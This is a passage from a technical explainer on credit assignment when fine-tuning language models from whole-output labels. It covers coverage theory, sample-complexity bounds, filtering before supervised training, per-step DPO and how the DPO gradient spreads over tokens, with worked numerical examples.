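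This theory, however, fits language models poorly. The proof relies on different beginnings leading to the same state, but a language model's state contains all the preceding text, so different beginnings never do. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-level DPO, step-level coverage essentially becomes whole-trajectory coverage. Their improvement applies more clearly to tasks such as robotics, where a robot can reach the same position by several routes.

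A language model may avoid part of this difficulty by generalising. Emadi points out that "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5" have the same content, and a model that treats them alike can combine evidence from both. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) uses the strict ratio in its formal results, but notes that theorists can relax it to count only differences that the learner's functions can represent. How much this helps a real language model is an empirical question.

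Fine-tuning also limits how bad coverage can get. The DPO theorem of Jia and colleagues assumes a cap on how far training can move any output's log-probability from its value under the reference model. If the reference model also generated the training outputs, the same cap limits whole-trajectory coverage, which starts at 1 and worsens only as the model moves away from the reference. The cap does not guarantee this limit for outputs from other systems, such as the WMT translations.

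### The price of a single label

A polynomial factor can still be large. Ren and Xie calculated it more exactly for a learner that works from a fixed dataset. In their setting, each step earns between 0 and 1, so totals run from 0 to *H*. With one label per trajectory, the learner needs about *H*⁴/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best achievable total, apart from coverage and logarithmic factors. They proved that their algorithm needs no more than this and that, in the worst case, no algorithm can succeed with fewer. The best earlier lower bound for data with step rewards was *H*³/ε², so having only the total increases the number of trajectories needed by a factor of *H*.

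If a task has 40 steps and the acceptable shortfall is 10% of the maximum, ε is 4. Ignoring constants, the formulas then give 160,000 trajectories with whole-output labels and 4,000 with step labels. If the same 40-to-1 ratio applied to the 28,000 English–German translations, which averaged 40 tokens, their whole-output labels would be worth about as much as token-by-token labels on 700 of them. The ratio comes from worst cases and need not hold for translation, but it shows that a result of "no harder up to polynomial factors" is compatible with a large practical advantage for finer labels.

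The example behind the lower bound shows why learning from whole-output labels can take so much data. At each step, one of two actions earns more on average, for example 0.75 instead of 0.25. The data contain both actions equally often, and the only unknown about the task is which action is better. The label is a pass or a fail, and the chance of a pass equals the average reward per step. In a trajectory of 40 steps, replacing one bad action with a good one raises that chance by 0.5/40, or 1.25 percentage points. A learner needs roughly 25,600 labelled trajectories before a difference that small is twice its standard error. The label contains information about every step, but the other 39 steps almost obscure the effect of any one.

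Ren and Xie replaced the scores with Bradley–Terry comparisons between two trajectories and obtained a similar guarantee, with the same leading dependence on *H* and coverage. But it also contains constants that depend on how decisive the comparisons are, and these can be huge. If the total reward ranges from 0 to 10 and each extra point adds 1 to the log-odds of being preferred, the guarantee requires about 44,000 times as many pairs. Annotators nearly always prefer an output that is far better, so their choices give almost no information about how much better it is. The DPO bound of Jia and colleagues has a similar exponential factor, which they regard as a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model.

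A learner that gathers its own data faces a related but different problem, because it can try actions that the existing data lack. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this case that needs on the order of *H*³/ε² trajectories, multiplied by the complexity of the candidate functions and by a coefficient called coverability. Coverability is the coverage that the best possible dataset for the task would have. The exponent of *H* isn't directly comparable with the higher one found by Ren and Xie, because Chen and colleagues scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. Their algorithm needs about *H* times as many trajectories as a standard one that sees step rewards, and preferences again give the same rate apart from constants.

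Learning from totals can be much harder than learning from step rewards even when outputs are short. Chen and colleagues also found a task with only two steps, where the reward depends on *d* numerical features. Known algorithms need about *d*²/ε² attempts with step rewards, while any algorithm that sees only totals needs a number that grows exponentially in *d*. Since their own algorithm is efficient whenever coverability is small, coverability must be very large in this task. Step rewards let the learner succeed anyway by exploiting the simple form of the reward function.

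### Labels that record only complete success

In all the results so far, the label reflects a sum of the step results, so improving one step improves the expected label whatever happens at the others. An "error-free" label is instead a product of the step results, because it is positive only if every step is right.

Ren and Xie proved that this change can make learning exponentially harder. Their example again has *H* steps with two options each, data from coin flips, and step-level coverage of 2. One particular sequence of options is labeled "success" and all others "failure". Until that sequence appears, every label in the dataset is the same, and the learner has almost no evidence about which option is right at any step. Any learner needs at least 2^(*H*−2) trajectories to bring the expected shortfall below one eighth, which is 262,144 trajectories for 20 steps. With step labels, a single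 trajectory would be enough, because each label would show which option was right at that step.

Ren and Xie measure how much a label hides with the reward process coefficient, the ratio of how far two sets of step rewards can differ to how much the resulting labels differ. In the coin-flip example, it is at least *H* × 2^(*H*−1), or about 10 million for 20 steps. Other rules for combining step rewards can also hide a great deal. If a score stops counting at the first failure, a trajectory that earns 1, 1 and then −1 gets a total of 1, the same as one that makes steady progress by earning 0.1 at each of ten steps.

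Emadi finds exponential difficulty for another reason. In this model, a learner wants to know from final outcomes whether an early step was good or bad, and the later steps blur the difference. Suppose a chain of reasoning is either on track or off track, and at each step has a 5% chance of switching from one to the other. A chain with a good start may go wrong later, and one with a bad start may recover. The fraction of the signal that survives each step, η, is then (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81, and after 20 steps only 1.5% remains. If *k* steps separate the step in question from the outcome, the number of outcomes needed is at least

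$$n \ge \frac{(1-e)^2}{\eta^{k} D}$$

where $D$ measures how strongly the good and bad versions of the step differ at first, and $e$ is the acceptable error rate of the test. The bound applies while $\eta^k D$ is at most 1.

Solving the formula for distance gives a critical horizon, the greatest distance from the outcome at which a given number of labels can still reveal a step's quality. With a million labels and $D$ = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and about 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of labels adds only 6.6 steps when η is 0.9. If different states always lead to different states, η is 1 and the signal doesn't fade.

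### Why the results are compatible

Jia, Ren, Chen and their colleagues obtain their positive results for labels that reflect a sum, assuming good coverage or coverability. Ren and Xie obtain an exponential lower bound when step-level coverage is still good but the label reflects a product instead. In their example, getting a step right affects the label only if all the other steps are also right, so the data would have to contain the entire correct sequence, and whole-trajectory coverage is 2^*H*.

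Emadi explains that the fading-signal result falls outside Jia and colleagues' theorem because coverage in that setting worsens exponentially with the horizon. The two analyses also give the learner different evidence. Emadi's lower bound applies to tests that look only at final outcomes. Jia and colleagues' learner also uses the intermediate states, so it can work backwards, learning first which late states tend to end well and then which early steps tend to lead to them. This works only if the same states, or states the learner recognises as similar, occur often enough in the data.

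These theorems establish what a good learner could extract from the labels. They assume that the true reward function, or for DPO the best policy, is among the candidates, and that the learner finds the best fit. None of them describes a DPO run of a few thousand steps on a particular dataset, and training with a simple loss may extract much less from the labels.

### When an "error-free" label is hard to learn from

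An "error-free" label is very informative when it is positive, because it vouches for all 40 tokens at once. Only the negative label leaves 820 candidates. Whether a dataset falls in the hard case therefore depends largely on how often error-free outputs occur, and this changes quickly with accuracy and length. If steps succeed or fail independently, the share of error-free outputs is:

| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
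|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 35% | 1.5% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.1% | about 1 in a trillion | practically none |

Ren and Xie's coin flips correspond to the bottom row. A competent model on a short task is near the top left, where positive labels are plentiful and a flagged output probably contains only one or two errors. A longer task can move the same model into the hard case. At 95% per-step accuracy, going from 10 steps to 100 reduces the share of error-free outputs from more than half to about one in 170. Only decisions that could go wrong count as steps, and a 40-token translation may contain far fewer than 40 of them, since many tokens follow almost automatically from the ones before.

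Emadi's analysis leads to the same distinction. Suppose an error is permanent, as a mistranslated word is, and each later step has a 5% chance of adding another. As the output gets longer, a good early step becomes harder to tell from a bad one, because more of the outputs that started well also get flagged. Emadi's general bound gives η ≤ 0.95 here, so at most 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of the signal remains after 100 steps.

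A developer can often avoid the hard case by keeping a count of errors instead of a flag. The MQM score is a weighted count, so correcting one mistake improves it even if nine others remain. A flag for "error-free or not" changes only when every mistake is corrected. In the translation experiment, DPO used the scores, while TWA-seq used only the flag. TWA-seq scored better on both metrics in both language pairs even though its labels contained less information, so how each method used its labels must have mattered as well.

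## What filtering keeps and what it throws away

Zhang and colleagues improved translation modestly with filter-then-train. Because this method only drops some outputs and trains the model to imitate the rest, we can calculate how much good text it loses and how many errors it lets through.

### Weights of zero and one

The developer collects outputs from the model or other systems. A person, another model or a program scores them, and the developer runs SFT on those that reach a threshold. If the model wrote the outputs, the developer can repeat the cycle with the improved model.

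Discarding an output has the same effect as multiplying its SFT loss by zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}} = -\sum_{i} w_i \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the score of } y_i \text{ reaches the threshold} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Plain SFT sets every $w_i$ to 1. In both filtering and plain SFT, all the tokens of an output share one weight. A rejected output has weight zero, so it adds nothing to the loss and the model learns nothing from it. If a model repeats the same mistake in many rejected outputs, filtering never penalises that mistake directly, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out. The mistake becomes less likely only if the accepted outputs teach the model to write something else.

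Filtering gives rejected outputs zero weight. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains why this is safer than giving them a negative weight. Training that only raises log-probabilities has a limit because a log-probability can't exceed 0, but training that lowers them has no limit and can ruin the model.

### How much correct text disappears

Suppose each output has ten sentences, each correct with probability 0.9 independently of the others. A filter that allows no errors keeps about 35% of outputs (0.9¹⁰). About 85% of the sentences in the discarded outputs are correct. A correct sentence survives only if the other nine are correct too, which happens about 39% of the time (0.9⁹), so the filter discards about 61% of all correct sentences.

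A more lenient threshold saves text but lets errors in:

| Errors allowed per output | Outputs kept | Correct sentences kept | Wrong sentences among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 39% | 0% |
| Up to one | 74% | 77% | 5.3% |
| Up to two | 93% | 95% | 8.3% |
| Any number (plain SFT) | 100% | 100% | 10% |

A filter that allows one error per output keeps 77% of the correct sentences but also 39% of the wrong ones. Only the strict filter, which allows no errors, removes every wrong sentence, but it also removes most of the correct ones because the two occur in the same outputs. This loss grows with output length, reaching 86% of the correct sentences when each output has 20 sentences.

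Filtering also changes the mix of outputs the model is trained on. At the same accuracy per sentence, 59% of five-sentence outputs pass the filter, compared with 12% of 20-sentence ones. If a dataset starts with equal numbers of both, the long outputs make up 17% of what remains, and the model may learn to write shorter answers.

Filtering removes difficult prompts in the same way. If a developer samples four answers per problem, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time contributes 3.6 correct answers on average, and one that it solves 5% of the time contributes 0.2. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that, on a large set of problems, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model almost always solved about 40% and almost always failed on about 18%. On some of the problems it often failed, the model repeatedly gave nearly the same wrong answer, which suggests a specific misunderstanding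 that a developer could correct. A filter discards those answers along with the ones that contain careless mistakes.

In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), this loss of hard problems limited the training data. The model that wrote the example proofs could solve only 768 of the problems unaided. Training a second model on those 768 proofs raised its mean proof score by 0.07, and including proofs that the first model had completed with hints added another 0.17. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the second model scored 59.9% after training on the 768 proofs alone, slightly below the baseline's 60.6%. Training on either of two filtered versions of the larger dataset raised the score by more than 4 points. The larger datasets had more examples as well as harder ones, so difficulty may not explain the whole gain.

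### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that works on smaller units can keep the good text around a bad passage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this in pretraining, the general training before fine-tuning. They wanted models that knew little about medicine but still knew biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. One filter dropped whole documents that a classifier judged to be medical. The other kept the documents but gave individual medical tokens zero weight in training, so the model did not learn to predict them. One version of this token filter left the medical tokens in the text for the model to read, and the other replaced them with a placeholder.

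The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. With 521-million-parameter models, they varied the threshold so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Token filtering harmed biology prediction less than document filtering did for the same harm to medical prediction. The researchers estimated that a model trained on unfiltered data could match the largest token-removal model at predicting medical text with less than 1/7,000 of its training computation, and the largest document-filtered model with about 1/30.

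The result shows how much precision a filter loses by judging whole documents, though it may not apply to errors. A classifier can often recognise a medical term from the surrounding text, but "15:45" in the train example looks just like a correct time, and finding the mistake means redoing the addition. Developers who have marked errors can apply the same idea in fine-tuning by keeping a faulty output and masking its wrong tokens.

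### Filtering as reinforcement learning

Filter-then-train looks like a way of preparing data, but it is also a simple form of reinforcement learning. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove this for REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that samples outputs from the model and multiplies the gradient of each one's log-probability by its reward. (The gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters.) Suppose $N$ outputs receive rewards $R_i$ of 1 or 0, and $N_+$ of them receive a 1. Then:

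$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = \frac{N_+}{N} \left[ \frac{1}{N_+} \sum_{i:\, R_i = 1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) \right]$$

The left side is the REINFORCE update, and the bracket is the SFT update on the outputs that pass the filter. Both point in the same direction, and if 40% of outputs pass, the REINFORCE step is 0.4 times as long as the SFT step.

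This equality requires outputs from the current model. For outputs from an older model or another system, Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, draw on a weaker result, that filtered SFT maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a short derivation. Let $\mu$ be the model that produced the data and $u = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$. Since $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$, the expected reward satisfies

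$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[u R] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[R\,(1 + \log u)\big]$$

Filtered SFT raises the log-probability of the rewarded outputs, the only part of the right side that training can change. The two sides are equal when $u$ is 1, and the gap between them grows as the model moves away from $\mu$. If a correct output becomes a tenth as likely as it was under $\mu$, $u$ is 0.1 but $1 + \log u$ is −1.3. Filtered SFT therefore penalises a model heavily for making any one of the kept outputs unlikely, even if it now solves the problem another way. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by reweighting the outputs during training, and report that this can improve on ordinary SFT with curated data.

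The link to reinforcement learning also helps show how much the rejected outputs add. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so making correct answers more likely in total is the same as making wrong answers less likely. With unlimited fresh samples, an update from the successes alone would point in the same direction as one from the failures alone. In practice, a developer has a few samples per prompt and often reuses them for several updates, so the two directions can differ.

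*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured the practical difference on mathematics problems, tuning each method separately. RAFT repeatedly filters the model's own answers and trains on the ones it keeps. RAFT++ also corrects for samples that no longer match the current model and limits the size of each change. Reinforce, PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods that also train against wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks.

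| Method | Use of wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | Discarded | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Discarded | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | Paired with correct ones | 48.8% | – |
| Reinforce | Made less likely | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Made less likely | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Made less likely | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 and 0.8 points of GRPO, the best method in the table, without learning directly from wrong answers. When Xiong and colleagues removed prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong, Reinforce improved markedly. GRPO ignores such prompts automatically because it scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt. The researchers suggest that a label based only on the final answer may be too coarse for negative examples to help much, which is the attribution explanation.

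Other evidence from the same experiments favours keeping the failures. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds, but its answers became less varied and GRPO overtook it. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its correct answers and another only against its wrong ones. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Training on correct answers improved Pass@1, but for *k* above 8 the model did worse than before training. Training against wrong answers improved Pass@k at nearly every *k* up to 256.

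The labels in that experiment covered whole answers, so the attribution problem doesn't always make coarse negative labels useless. Whether they help seems to depend on the starting model. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer moves probability to the model's other candidate answers, which helps if many of them are right. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training only against failures worked about as well as training only on successes where the model was already strong, but successes were a more reliable signal where it was weak.

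### Errors that pass the filter

If the judge in the ten-sentence example detects only 80% of errors instead of all of them, about 43% of outputs pass, and one in five of those contains at least one wrong sentence. SFT raises the probability of the wrong sentences just as it does for the correct ones.

In mathematics, a program usually checks only the final answer, so a solution can pass despite a bad step. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) give an example in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. A model correctly answered that she needs $5 more, but its solution also included a false statement, which it never used, that the total she needs is 100 × 2 = 200.

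The researchers studied how such steps affect training. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions modelled on two standard collections, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems). They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-Math and Llama 2, on datasets of increasing size. The models improved slowly with plain SFT. The researchers' fitted curves imply that doubling the data cut the error rate by about 10% on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

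Next they applied filter-then-train to the fine-tuned model's own solutions. They sampled 100 solutions per problem and kept up to four different ones with the right answer. Training the original model on these worked as well as SFT on twice as many problems from GPT-4 and Gemini. Training on a single self-written solution per problem still beat training on one from the stronger models by more than a percentage point, so variety was not the only reason. The self-written solutions were more probable under the original model, and the researchers argue that this made them easier to learn without memorising.

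But with the number of problems fixed, adding more self-written solutions eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse. Setlur and colleagues suspected that the bad steps were the cause. To test this, they took steps that usually led the model to a wrong answer and inserted them into correct solutions. Every solution still ended with the right answer, so it would have passed the filter. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the SFT model that had generated the steps, and often produced more steps of the same kind.

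### Per-step DPO

Setlur and colleagues then used the wrong solutions that filtering throws away, pairing them with correct ones in standard DPO. This gave no improvement over SFT, even after they tuned β. Training on such a pair raises the probability of every step in the correct solution, including any bad ones, and lowers the probability of every step in the wrong solution, including the good ones.

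They got a different result by first locating the failure in each wrong solution. If a model can still finish correctly from a given point, the mistake probably comes later. So for each step $i$ they had the model complete the solution several times from that point, and estimated

$$Q_i = P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{problem and steps } 1 \text{ to } i), \qquad A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

The advantage of step $i$, $A_i$, is how much the step changes the chance of success. For example, a wrong solution might have five steps with $Q$ values of 0.9, 0.85, 0, 0 and 0. The third step has an advantage of −0.85 and is where the solution went wrong. Per-step DPO cuts the solution off after that step and uses the truncated version as the dispreferred output, with a complete correct solution as the preferred one. DPO then doesn't penalise the last two steps, which only followed from the mistake,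 but it still penalises the first two, which were fine.

The researchers generated eight wrong solutions per problem. To calculate $Q$, they counted a point as recoverable if at least one of five completions reached the right answer. A step with a 20% chance of success per attempt gets a $Q$ of 0.67, so $Q$ is low only at steps from which the model almost never recovers.

Per-step DPO beat both SFT and filter-then-train at every dataset size. It performed as well as SFT trained on about eight times as many synthetic problems, while filtering matched SFT trained on twice as many. It also raised the accuracy of the model trained on deliberately inserted bad steps by more than 6%. In a fuller version, the researchers also cut correct solutions at their first low-value step and used the truncated solutions as dispreferred outputs, which further lowered the error rate on MATH at every dataset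 size.

In theory, the method weights each step separately instead of giving the whole output one weight. Setlur and colleagues proved that DPO has the same optimum as SFT with each step weighted by $\exp(A_i/\beta)$ if the two outputs in a pair share their beginning and the preferred next step is chosen according to its advantage. The pairs in their main experiments don't meet this condition because the preferred solution usually starts differently, so the theorem is more useful for understanding the idea behind the method than for predicting the results.

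The eightfold figure counts problems and solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini, but not the completions needed to find the bad steps. If each solution has six steps, sampling five completions per step for eight wrong solutions takes 240 completions per problem. The comparison between standard and per-step DPO uses the same loss and answer checker, so it is good evidence that the location of a fault matters. But the extra completions also gave per-step DPO far more labelled outputs.

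Each of those labels applied to a whole output, and the information about individual steps came from comparing many completions that shared a beginning. A developer with a reliable checker and enough computing power can therefore overcome much of the attribution problem without finer labels. The method fails if the completions are misleading. In a toy path-finding task, it helped after 60 or 200 rounds of SFT but not after 580, when the model had memorised the training examples and could complete them whether or not it could work out the crucial step.

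### When filtering beats plain SFT

Filtering matters most when a model learns from its own outputs. Training on an unfiltered random sample of those outputs pushes the model, on average, toward what it already does, so any consistent improvement has to come from selection. Corrêa and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 puzzles about rearranging stacked blocks. The model solved 52 puzzles before training, 154 after five rounds of training on only its valid plans, and 79 after five rounds on all its plans. The unfiltered version gained less even though it trained on 4,017 examples in the last round, compared with 356 for the filtered version. The researchers attributed the smaller gain to better command of the puzzle format. They tested on the same puzzles they used to generate the training plans, and their filter also preferred shorter plans, so the size of the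 advantage may differ elsewhere.

When the outputs come from another model, filtering sometimes helps and sometimes makes little difference. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model learned from a smaller one's reasoning. It averaged 53.5% when trained only on solutions with correct answers, 50.0% when trained on all solutions, and 50.3% when trained only on those with wrong answers. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) also found that training only on correct solutions worked better than training on all of them, and training only on wrong ones did clearly worst. But in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), training on 50 wrong solutions improved a model's reasoning about as much as training on 50 correct ones.

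Task difficulty may explain some of this variation. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained three models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about reaching a target number, which the models could hardly solve beforehand. They used equally large sets of correct and wrong solutions. Training on correct solutions brought accuracy to between 34% and 38%, while training on wrong ones brought it to between 16% and 21%. On MATH, by contrast, a 2-billion-parameter model learned more from a larger model's solutions than from correct human-written ones, even when the larger model's final answers were wrong. The researchers attribute this partly to a style closer to the smaller model's own, and partly to the valid steps that many wrong solutions contain.

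## How a preference pair is spread over every token

A filter gives every token in an output the same weight, either one or zero. DPO also gives every token in an output the same weight, but the weight is negative for the dispreferred output. When Setlur and colleagues trained with DPO on whole wrong solutions, they saw no improvement over SFT until they cut each solution off at its faulty step. The gradient of the DPO loss explains why the position of the cut could matter so much.

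### The gradient of the DPO loss

Let $m = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$ be the margin, which measures how much more the preferred output's log-probability has risen since training began than the dispreferred one's. The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, and training moves the parameters against its gradient. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, so the loss falls at the rate $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ as the margin grows. The reference model is frozen, so the margin changes only through the current model's log-probabilities, each of which is a sum over tokens. Together these facts give the direction of the update:

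$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = c\,\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big], \qquad c = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

Each term in the first sum is the change that would make one token of the preferred output more likely. The second sum does the same for the dispreferred output, but the minus sign reverses each change, so it would make the token less likely. The same number $c$ multiplies every term, regardless of whether the token is right or wrong or why the annotator preferred one output.

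DPO gives every token in a pair the same weight, but the weight differs between pairs. With β = 0.1, it is 0.05 at the start of training, when the margin is zero. It falls to 0.038 at a margin of 5 and 0.0007 at a margin of 50, and it rises to 0.062 at a margin of −5, when the model has moved the wrong way. DPO therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

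### A pair worked by hand

Suppose the train in the earlier example arrives at 15:55 on platform 4. A model gives two answers, each with one mistake:

- Preferred: "It arrives at 15:55 on platform 2"
- Dispreferred: "It arrives at 15:45 on platform 4"

The annotator prefers the first because the time matters more than the platform. For simplicity, treat each word, time and number as one token.

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token and then converts the scores into probabilities. Raising a token's own logit by a small amount raises its log-probability by $1 - p$ times that amount, where $p$ is its current probability. Raising the logit of a competing token with probability $q$ lowers the first token's log-probability by $q$ times the amount. At the start of training $c$ is 0.05, and the first DPO update pushes the logits of the written tokens as follows:

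| Tokens | Push in the preferred output | Push in the dispreferred output |
|---|---|---|
| "It arrives at" | 0 | 0 |
| The time | "15:55": +0.05 | "15:45": −0.05 |
| "on" (*p* = 0.9 in both) | +0.005 | −0.005 |
| "platform" (*p* = 0.98 in both) | +0.001 | −0.001 |
| The platform number | "2" (*p* = 0.4): +0.03 | "4" (*p* = 0.5): −0.025 |

The first three tokens are the same in both answers and follow the same text, so their gradients are identical and cancel exactly. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the model assigns a low probability to a correct token in this shared beginning, the pair gives no direct signal to make that token more likely.

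At the fourth token the answers differ but the context is still the same, so the probabilities cancel. This leaves a push of exactly 0.05 towards "15:55" and 0.05 away from "15:45", which is what the annotator wanted.

After the two answers diverge, even the words they share have different contexts. The word "on" follows "15:55" in one answer and "15:45" in the other, so its two gradients may not cancel. The update makes "on" slightly more likely after the right time and slightly less likely after the wrong one, although the word is equally good in both places.

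The update does the most harm at the last token, where it makes the wrong platform number more likely and the right one less likely. It pushes on these numbers at least half as strongly as it does on the time. If the annotator had cared about the platform instead, the labels would have been reversed, and DPO would have taught the right platform and the wrong time.

When DPO is applied to whole functions, it often penalises correct lines of code along with the faulty ones. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a function with a mistake on line 16, where DPO also penalises the lines that follow, even though a correct version would continue with the same lines.

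### What shared parameters cancel

A model computes the logits after "15:55" and after "15:45" with the same parameters, and the two contexts are nearly alike. Raising the logit of "on" in one and lowering it in the other therefore has little overall effect. The table leaves this out and shows the logits as if they could change separately.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, measured this in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They trained it with DPO to judge the sentiment of short posts, using pairs such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". For one pair, they compared the gradients of individual tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The similarity was below zero between "positive"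 and "negative", but much higher for words that appeared in both answers, and close to 1 for some of them. DPO subtracts one gradient from the other, so gradients that point the same way largely cancel, while opposed ones reinforce each other.

Shared parameters thus reduce the effect of words that the two outputs have in common, but they don't separate the difference that mattered from the others. In the train example, "2" and "4" are competing tokens in similar contexts, just like the two times, so their updates also reinforce each other. Two long answers to an open question may share hardly any text, in which case almost every token belongs to some difference between them.

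### Gradient dilution

Fodeh and colleagues call it gradient dilution when updates go largely to tokens that have no bearing on the preference. They studied models that extract information from text and write it in JSON, a data format full of brackets, quotation marks and repeated field names. The preferred and dispreferred records in a pair may differ only in one label, such as the type of relation between two scientific terms.

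They divide the tokens after the first difference into two groups. Critical tokens determine whether the record is correct, for example by naming a label or quoting the evidence for it. All other tokens, such as punctuation and field names, are non-critical. The update then splits into two parts:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = c\,(G_{\text{crit}} + G_{\text{non}})$$

Each $G$ is the sum of the gradients of that group's tokens in the preferred output, minus the same sum for the dispreferred output. On average, critical tokens made up 20.0% of the tokens in correct records in a dataset of messages between patients and clinicians, and 13.4% in one of scientific texts. These figures overstate the share of tokens that decide the preference in a single pair. If a record contains ten labels and the two outputs differ on one, the other nine count as critical but have nothing to do with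 the preference.

A group with more tokens doesn't necessarily have a larger gradient. Every token has the same coefficient $c$, but the push on its own logit is $c(1-p)$, so a token with a probability of 0.99 gets one-fiftieth the push of a token with a probability of 0.5. Suppose 15 of 100 tokens are critical and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.5. If the other 85 each have a probability of 0.99, the critical tokens get 90% of the total push. If the other 85 each have a probability of 0.9, the critical tokens get 47%. A fine-tuned model usually gives the next bracket in JSON a probability near 1, so counting tokens exaggerates how much the formatting dilutes the signal. Fodeh and colleagues also measured gradients directly and found that a visible part of the update still went to formatting with DPO and several variants.

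*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) reports a similar inequality in reinforcement learning for reasoning. The researchers sorted the tokens of each response into ten groups by how widely the model spread its attention when processing them, then compared each group's gradient with the gradient from all tokens. The groups contributed unequally even though they had the same formal weight, and the groups that contributed most changed over the course of training.

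Irrelevant tokens can also weaken the signal indirectly, because DPO's weight $c$ shrinks as the total margin grows, whichever tokens widened it. Suppose each output contains 100 incidental tokens, and training has made each one about 16% more likely in the preferred output and about 14% less likely in the dispreferred output. Each log-probability has changed by 0.15, so together they have widened the margin by 30. With β = 0.1, $c$ drops from 0.05 to 0.0047. The decisive token now gets less than a tenth of its original push, even if its own probability hasn't changed.

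One way to test whether dilution matters is to leave the uninformative tokens out of the margin. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, did this with the most common tokens, mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "of". In a well-known dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, 69 token types made up 55.1% of all response tokens. To check how much information these tokens carry about the preferences, the researchers removed different sets of tokens from the answers and had a reward model choose between them. It agreed with the human choice on 67.8% of the full pairs, 61.4% when the frequent tokens were removed, 56.7% when equally many random tokens were removed, and 51.7%, close to chance, when only the frequent tokens remained. The edited answers were no longer normal text, so the figures are a rough guide.

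Removing the frequent tokens from the DPO margin, while keeping them in the text that the model reads, produced modest gains. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate rose from 49.7% to 52.8% on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to open questions, and from 52.1% to 53.4% on Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder questions. So uninformative tokens had been making DPO slightly less effective. The remaining tokens still had equal coefficients, including those in incidental differences such as the platform number.

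### Reading DPO as a method that learns token values

Many updates together may assign credit much more precisely than a single gradient update does. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO can be read as learning a value for every token, even though its labels cover whole outputs.

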